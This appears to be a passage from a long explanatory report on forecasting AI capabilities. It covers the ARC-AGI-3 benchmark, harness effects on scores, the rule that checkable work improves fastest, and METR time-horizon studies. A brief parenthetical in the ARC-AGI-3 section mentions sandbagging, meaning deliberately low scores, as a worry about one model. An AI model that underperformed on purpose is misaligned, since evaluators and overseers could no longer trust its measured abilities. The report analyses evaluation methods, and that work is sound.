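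All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump in performance. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a task, the retrieval problem, that a transformer (the usual design for a language model) needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Adding the last necessary layer makes a real difference, however the task is scored. This proves that such tasks exist, but not that the abilities people have called emergent arise this way.

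The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without. If one run in ten learns a skill at one model size, five in ten at the next and nine in ten at the largest, the average across runs rises smoothly even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. A forecaster could then use the average to predict how common the skill will be, but not whether the next model will have it.

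### Would smoother measures have given warning?

The ten-step calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the surprise on MATH came from the scoring. If every problem took ten independent steps, a score of 6.9% would mean about 77% accuracy per step, and 50.3% would mean about 93%. This change looks less dramatic, but the error rate per step still fell from 23% to 7% in under a year. Someone who had tracked that rate until 2021 would not have known that Google was about to train Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

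Smoother measures should help forecasters more when developers keep improving models in the same way. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 solves 0.1%, 0.6% and 3% of ten-step problems. Its final scores are still low, but if its accuracy per step keeps rising by 0.1, it could solve a third of the problems two improvements later. To make this kind of forecast, a forecaster has to know roughly how many steps the task takes, and nobody knew that for the Riemann hypothesis. The all-or-nothing score still matters to users, because one wrong step makes a proof invalid.

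OpenAI has published figures for log-perplexity, a smooth measure that covers the period of its mathematical breakthroughs. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives results from tests on the company's internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to solve open mathematics problems. The decline could have shown that models were still improving, but not that they would start solving open problems at 0.76, which OpenAI learned by trying.

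Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that log-perplexity does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering it. OpenAI still expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.7. Others can check this forecast if OpenAI keeps publishing its figures, but they cannot tell from it which weaknesses will disappear.

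## ARC-AGI-3: a gap that closed within six months

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that the AI systems of the day mostly cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released the third test, ARC-AGI-3, in late March 2026, and every frontier model it tested scored below 1%. On 3 September, the foundation reported a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

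Part of that rise came from better models and part from a change of harness. ARC Prize and OpenAI have published enough scores to estimate how much each contributed.

### The first two tests

In 2019, Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the newest test. Larger language models did not do much better until they learned to reason at length. After OpenAI's o3 made that jump in December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called for people to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By that December, the startup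 Poetiq had scored 75% on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2 and its own software, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, each with several levels. At every turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

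Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

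The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games, with ten people playing each one. It considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they saw it. People can therefore solve every game in the test, but a typical person does not solve all of them.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. The 25 public games are easier, and anyone can play them. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test companies' models. The last 55 are fully private and are for an annual competition. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones so that practising on the public set would help less.

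### The squared efficiency score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, not only on whether the player wins. For a level that people complete in $h$ actions and the model in $a$, the model receives

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The human figure $h$ is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 100, it scores $(10/100)^2 = 0.01$, or 1%. Without the square it would get 10%. The square is meant to penalise a model that tries everything until something works. In official runs, the model in this example would score 0, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't count against the model.

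Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Very different performances can therefore produce scores that are hard to interpret, as these invented models show:

| Invented model | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people | 25% |
| Finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people, then gets stuck | 40% |
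| Finishes only the first level, with four times as many actions as people | 0.4% |

A model that scores below 1% may still have some ability, and an average person scores below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The foundation has also changed how it sets the human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the technical report uses the median instead and gives slightly different launch scores, all still below 1%.

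### From below 1% to 99.9%

ARC Prize's basic setup, now called the Standard harness, shows the model the game and lets it carry notes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the model developer's features for managing long conversations. The table lists the main results from 2026.

| Reported | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
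| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

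With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, as expected, since the public set is easier. So its 38.3% does not show that it could beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two figures. Many reports of Astra's success made a similar mistake by comparing its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and admits that the site's own launch coverage had made it.

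Even with the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol had two months earlier. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It averaged about half as many moves per level, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

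The gap remains for some models. ARC Prize's list for October and November includes Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, so a model can be good at inferring rules from examples and still be bad at discovering them through play. All frontier models had this weakness in March, but by November it was mostly limited to smaller or cheaper models.

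### What the Standard harness discarded

Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open mathematical problem, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced the low score largely to two features of the harness.

First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 picture takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 pictures, while people need about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of one public game.

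Bigio and Sanders then ran the same model with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

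Since the model was the same, the extra 25 percentage points came from better elicitation. OpenAI changed both settings and published only the combined result, so it is unclear which mattered more. The company also has an interest in showing that its model was better than it looked. But ARC Prize later found a 37-point gap between the two harnesses in its own tests of Astra, so OpenAI's result is not the only evidence for the effect.

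This finding casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 &amp; Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts together with the models' reasoning, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the results as flaws in reasoning. Some of those errors may have been real, since OpenAI reran only GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that loses its plan after each move will also seem to reason badly, and it is hard to distinguish the two problems by looking only at the moves.

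Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that lost reasoning was a large part of the problem. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%, and even with reasoning effort set to none it reached 96.7%, according to The Next Web. Extra reasoning probably helped with the Standard harness partly because the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out. The adapter scores are too close to 100% to show whether effort still made a difference.

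The better harness was also cheaper. Astra's best Standard run cost $26,098 and its best adapter run cost $18,817. In the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

By this evidence, part of the weakness was not structural. The model's weights stay fixed while it plays, but for games of this length it is enough to keep a good record of what has happened. (Low scores can also be deliberate, a behaviour called sandbagging, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the worries about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.)

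### Which harnesses are fair?

A harness can also raise the score because its designers have solved part of the problem themselves. To make this point, the foundation released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players.

A harness built by a team at Duke University is a more realistic example. It lets a model write Python code to search the record of its past actions. The team developed it using three public games. On a version of another public game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, which shows that the model could read the pictures and enter its moves well enough to play. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. Because a harness may help greatly on one game and not at all on another, success on a few games is a poor basis for predicting success on others.

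At launch, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. It argued in its technical report that a generally intelligent system would not need outside help with each new task, since ordinary people do not. It therefore described its official tests as using no harness. However, some software has to show the model each picture and control what it remembers, and how the software does this turned out to matter a great deal.

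After OpenAI published its rerun, Chollet changed his criteria for acceptable test setups, in comments that The Decoder quotes. He rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. This would mean that settings differed between companies, which he thought acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

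This is a sensible rule for finding out what a model can do, because memory features that help with any long task are part of the product people use. It is less useful for comparing models, since a higher score may reflect a better memory feature. ARC Prize now publishes Standard harness and adapter scores separately, and which one is used can change which model comes first. With the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). With adapters, GPT-6.2 leads with 100%. ARC Prize's list has Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, which must be its adapter score. The gap between the two scores is even larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

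The competition has different rules and allows systems built specially for the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that these entries run under strict limits on computing power. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. According to its press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the Austrian Fields Model Initiative came second among 4,923 teams, 1.40 percentage points behind Tufa Labs and 11.86 ahead of a team from Nvidia.

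Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in summer 2025, scoring 12.58% with a small image network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture. That contest used only three hidden games, so the two scores are not comparable. But the result showed that software built for such games could make some progress on them months before general models scored under 1%.

The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from such harnesses would end up in companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had. Something like this seems to have happened with memory, although companies may have developed their memory features for other reasons. Alexis Fox, the first author of the work on the Duke harness, won the competition's best-paper prize with a similar idea, in which the model receives a complete history of what it has seen and done and searches it with code.

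### Better reasoning, or practice on similar games?

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, while the best Claude model had scored 0.5% in March. Harnesses do not explain the increase. Both figures come from official tests on the semi-private games. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan.

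Another possibility is that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar games. Unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was in development after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have generated practice games, recorded successful play, and rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules, all without access to the private games. This is a guess, because the company has not explained the gain.

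The suspicion has some precedent. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. These tests store colours as numbers. The prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think did not explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the tests do. This suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles, but does not show how much they helped.

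A second set of unfamiliar games can help distinguish general improvement from practice on one format. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, about the same as Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning argued that this pattern fits training on games of the same genre.

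Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one poor result on an unusual game might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it lost by a wide margin overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve on Witness as a whole, though by much less.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice with the format alone should have given Opus 5 little or no gain on Witness, while better general reasoning alone might have produced similar gains on both tests. But the gains are not strictly comparable in size, because the tests have different scoring rules and may differ in difficulty. Squaring the score also exaggerates some improvements. If a model goes from using four times as many actions as people to twice as many, its score on the levels it completes rises from 6% to 25%.

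Astra's training raises the same question, and there seem to be no published Witness results for the model. Its behaviour suggests more than memorised tricks. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. This method could work on many other puzzles, although the model may still have learned it by practising similar games.

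### How much did each cause contribute?

Four scores on the semi-private games are enough for a rough estimate. Three come from ARC Prize. The fourth is OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 30% with the harness used for Astra, as quoted by a commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*.

| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
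| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total rise is 92 percentage points. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds 37. In the opposite order, the harness adds about 22 points and the model about 70. Each change adds more when the other is already in place, because a good memory is more useful to a model that can work out the rules.

The model's share is hard to divide further. It includes whatever Astra gained from better general reasoning, practice on similar games, and any changes to its architecture. The weakness was a training artifact to the extent that these gains came from new training data or rewards, but the scores do not show how much of them did.

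### Why a new benchmark starts with a gap

The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure what the foundation calls the residual gap between AI and human intelligence. Its technical report describes this gap as a moving target that requires a new test whenever AI catches up. So each version begins with tasks that people can do and current models can't. Low scores at launch confirm that the designers found such tasks, but they give little indication of how long the weakness will last.

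Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 tasks that people can do. Someone collects those 100 into a benchmark, on which the model scores 0%. The next model fails 50 of the 1,000. If all 50 are among the old failures, it scores 50% on the benchmark. If its failures are unrelated to the old model's, it fails about five of the 100 and scores about 95%. In both cases, its success rate on all the tasks has risen from 90% to 95%. The benchmark makes the first model look incapable and the next model's progress look sudden. In the second case, it also leaves out about 45 of the new model's 50 failures.

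ARC-AGI-3 is a milder case. The foundation removed games that people could not solve or that random moves could win, but its technical report does not mention removing games because a model had solved them. The designers selected mostly through the format, which they chose to test abilities that the earlier tests did not measure. Choosing games that people could finish also widened the gap between people and models.

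Tasks selected this way can also expose long-lasting weaknesses. KataGo's trouble with rings would qualify for such a benchmark, and it persisted through repeated attempts to fix it. The three ARC tests lasted for very different periods, although the foundation chose their tasks for similar reasons. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one year, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months.

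Some people did expect AI to beat ARC-AGI-3. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* suggested that the low scores might be temporary, lasting only until models had better memories or understood unfamiliar games better. In a Fast Company forecast quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet himself expected companies to beat the test as they had beaten ARC-AGI-2, by trying to anticipate every possible task in training, but with more difficulty and at greater expense. He was right that they would beat it, but he gave no date in the quoted passage, and they took less time than they had with either earlier test.

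The person who posted the quotation predicted that models would score well, enthusiasts would see proof that artificial general intelligence was near, and Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test and release ARC-AGI-4. Models did score well within months. But ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and progress towards generalisation, rather than dismissing it as gaming. It added that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

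ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. Given how the foundation chooses its tests, low scores at launch are a safe prediction. Predicting how long scores will stay low would require other evidence, such as whether developers can generate similar practice tasks and check the answers automatically.

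## Checkable and uncheckable work: predicting weakness from what can be trained

AI weaknesses with clock faces, shift ciphers and competition mathematics shrank quickly, and for all three a computer can supply practice problems and mark the answers. Some writers have turned this into a general rule that AI systems become very good at work a computer can check or simulate, and lag at the rest. If the rule holds, then unlike the other methods, it could predict weaknesses in kinds of work that nobody has tested and give a reason to expect them to last.

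### Moravec's paradox

An earlier rule of this kind, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that the longer ago a skill evolved, the harder it should be to build into a machine. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it may feel hard only because people are not very good at it.

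Moravec's rule, that older skills are harder to build into machines, worked well for predicting which broad classes of tasks would be hard. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, while many robotics experts still doubt that general-purpose robots will be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years (Lee 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). But the rule gets the order wrong within robotics. Walking is far older than hammering, so it should be harder to build, yet it turned out to be easier.

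The robotics startup Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulation, where it got years' worth of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further adjustment. Lee contrasts this with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated hand learned to hammer by trial and error alone and ended up with an awkward grip. The floor is easy to simulate because it stays still whatever the robot does. A hammer is harder to simulate because it shifts in the hand, and a simulation that gets the friction slightly wrong can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. Engineers call this difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

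### How an automatic check becomes a skill

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the steps in the better answers more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely. In a common form of the method, the change to the model's weights $\theta$ is

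$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $r_i$ is the mark for answer $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the average mark, and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to problem $x$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change that raises this probability fastest.

If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so training only works on problems the model sometimes solves.

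An invented example shows how this produces a skill that nobody wrote into the program. Suppose a model checks its work on 10% of problems and gets 90% of those right. It answers the rest at once and gets 30% of them right. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the odds of checking by $e^{d}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two success rates, here 0.6. After ten rounds the odds have risen from 1:9 to about 45:1, and the model checks its work 98% of the time, although the program marked only the final answers. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy describing something similar, in which models trained on automatic rewards spontaneously learned to break problems into intermediate calculations.

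The method may strengthen existing abilities more than it creates new ones. *RL Environments are the new data labelling*, by mtrajan, describes a 2025 comparison of models before and after such training. The trained models were right more often on the first attempt, but when both had hundreds of attempts, the untrained ones solved more problems. If the chance of success per attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 2% chance becomes 98% over 200 attempts. Still, making rare successes reliable can help a model a lot on work that consists of many small steps, such as a proof.

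### What has to be checkable?

Karpathy's version of the rule, also quoted by Willison, concerns how much an AI system can practise. The system must be able to start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward for each automatically. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. A task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

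The speed of a check limits how many answers a developer can mark. If a check takes ten seconds and 1,000 checks run at once, a developer can mark 8.6 million answers a day. If the only way to check a business plan is to trade for a year, 1,000 trial businesses produce 1,000 results a year. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

Toner includes verification as one of four sources of jaggedness. The other three can cause trouble even when the result is easy to check:

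- **Context.** A codebase is text that someone can paste into a model. By contrast, one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University manages grants through awkward web portals and partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception.
- **Adversaries.** A scientist's AI assistant has nobody working against it, while a customer service or military system does.
- **Physical presence.** Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds out why they don't work and builds others. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, but only because of decades of hands-on experience.

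Lee applies the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated training and the real world, to office work. Programming languages have exact rules, and Lean turns mathematical proof into something like programming, so skills learned in training carry over to real work. Almost every other white-collar job involves dealing with people, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

These accounts agree about the easiest and hardest cases and differ about those in between:

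| Task | Can a computer check the result? | Can it simulate the situation? | Toner's other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes | Yes | None |
| Playing Go against an attacker | Yes | Yes | Adversary |
| Hammering a nail | Yes | Not accurately | Physical presence |
| Getting a grant payment approved | Yes | No, it depends on officials | Context |
| Writing a good novel | No | No, it depends on readers | Perhaps none |

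An AI that succeeds at proofs but writes mediocre novels would therefore fit every version. The middle rows are more useful for telling the versions apart. KataGo's losses to ring attacks count against any version based only on checking and simulation, because the flaw survived even though Go has an exact score and a perfect simulator.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Leaving out lucky guesses, the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$ is

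$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, $\beta$ is about 0.6. At that value a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of only about 24 minutes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks. The figures are old, but few other sources compare so many kinds of work on one scale.

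| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Driving fits the rule, particularly Lee's and Toner's versions, because it takes place among people in the physical world. Computer use fits less well. Benchmarks used programs to check whether an agent had changed a setting or filled in a form, yet models were far behind people. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* reports that people complete about 73% of the tasks in one such benchmark, OSWorld, with a median time of under two minutes. The best systems of the time completed a little over 40%.

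Poor tools may explain part of the gap. OSWorld traces 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, although METR notes that this might not explain similar results on WebArena, where models could read a page's structure as text. But computer use was improving about as fast as programming. A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling. Checkability was therefore a poor guide to how good models were at using computers, but it was consistent with how fast they improved.

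Even this is weak support, because nearly every domain in the comparison was a benchmark that is easy to score. METR points out that reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on such tasks, and that the comparison mostly leaves out the main skills of management and nursing.

The rule also doesn't predict results on particular tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. All of these tasks were scored automatically.

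### Faster progress on well-specified tasks

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

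The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders therefore cannot judge how convincing it is.

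This result appears to fit the rule but covers only one kind of work. The index consists of easily verified tasks, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). To support the rule, someone would also have to show that progress on other work did not speed up as much.

Two weeks later, METR published results on harder-to-check work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities relevant to AI research, including some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and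 did worse than people.

This is better evidence because the judgment tasks come from the same field as the programming tasks that models do so well. But it shows where models stood in November 2026, not how fast they are improving. They could be behind on judgment tasks and still be improving at the same rate, as with computer use in 2025.

### Professional work

A similar gap appears between benchmarks and ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes their staff's tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

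Part of this gap is unrelated to checking. METR's benchmark times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four. Context, which is on Toner's list but not among Karpathy's conditions, could therefore explain most of the difference. Other evidence points to checking, though, since METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests check it.

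Two benchmarks from late 2025 used human judges to evaluate AI on paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals to compare AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. GPT-5's work won or tied in 39% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, reached 71%. For the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video games. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

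Both scores are a year old and are weak evidence about current systems, but the rule has trouble explaining them. Neither kind of work had a simple automatic check, so the rule gives no reason to expect such different scores. The size of the projects and the files involved probably matter more. GDPval scores also rose as fast as the rule would predict for checkable work, which is hard to explain unless OpenAI had found a way to train on tasks like these.

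Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 are equally mixed, though one person's trials can only illustrate the point. When asked to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, the model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Business plans are a standard example of uncheckable work, yet Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students. But the trial stopped before anyone could find out whether the business would make money.

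The poetry course fits the rule better. Fable had other agents compare its claims with the sources, and Mollick found no major errors. The remaining faults were in taste and interpretation. For example, some confident readings of poems ignored what W. H. Auden, who had taught the original course, wrote about those poems.

### Strong without a check, weak with one

The clearest counterexample to the rule that models are better at work that can be checked automatically comes from 2022, when language models wrote fluent prose but struggled with basic arithmetic. A calculator can check arithmetic, while nobody can automatically check prose. Those models got most of their skill from next-word prediction, so they were good at what was abundant on the web. The rule began to fit once developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning. It describes one way of training models, and a different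 way could produce a different pattern.

Another exception arises because some mistakes do more harm than others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that AI tools for writing research reports had proved more useful than agents that shop on the web. A flight purchase is much easier to check than a long report, but a reader can ignore a bad paragraph, while a wrong ticket costs money. Narayanan therefore wants to measure reliability separately from capability.

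### Was the rule fitted after the fact?

This rule is flexible enough to explain almost any result. Someone applying it can attribute a model's success at a task to some way of checking the work, and its failure to some part of the task that was hard to check or simulate. Toner's four sources make such explanations even easier to find, since nearly every job involves at least one of them.

Wei's evidence has a related problem. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far, but also notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly measure checkable tasks, most recorded successes will be on checkable tasks whether or not the rule is true.

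Wei, Toner and Karpathy all published versions of the rule in 2025, before much of the evidence arrived, which counts in its favour. The following year, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics, while METR found models lagging on judgment. Toner had named business strategy, event planning and arranging children's summer camps as tasks without a good reward signal. This was a reasonable prediction about a class of tasks, but a loose one, because Toner did not say how large the gap would be or when it would close.

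A fairer test would have people rate several hundred tasks for checkability, ease of simulation and the rest before seeing any scores. Researchers could then see how well each rating predicted the next year's improvement. Without such ratings, no one can tell which of the four versions is best.

### Can a grader replace a check?

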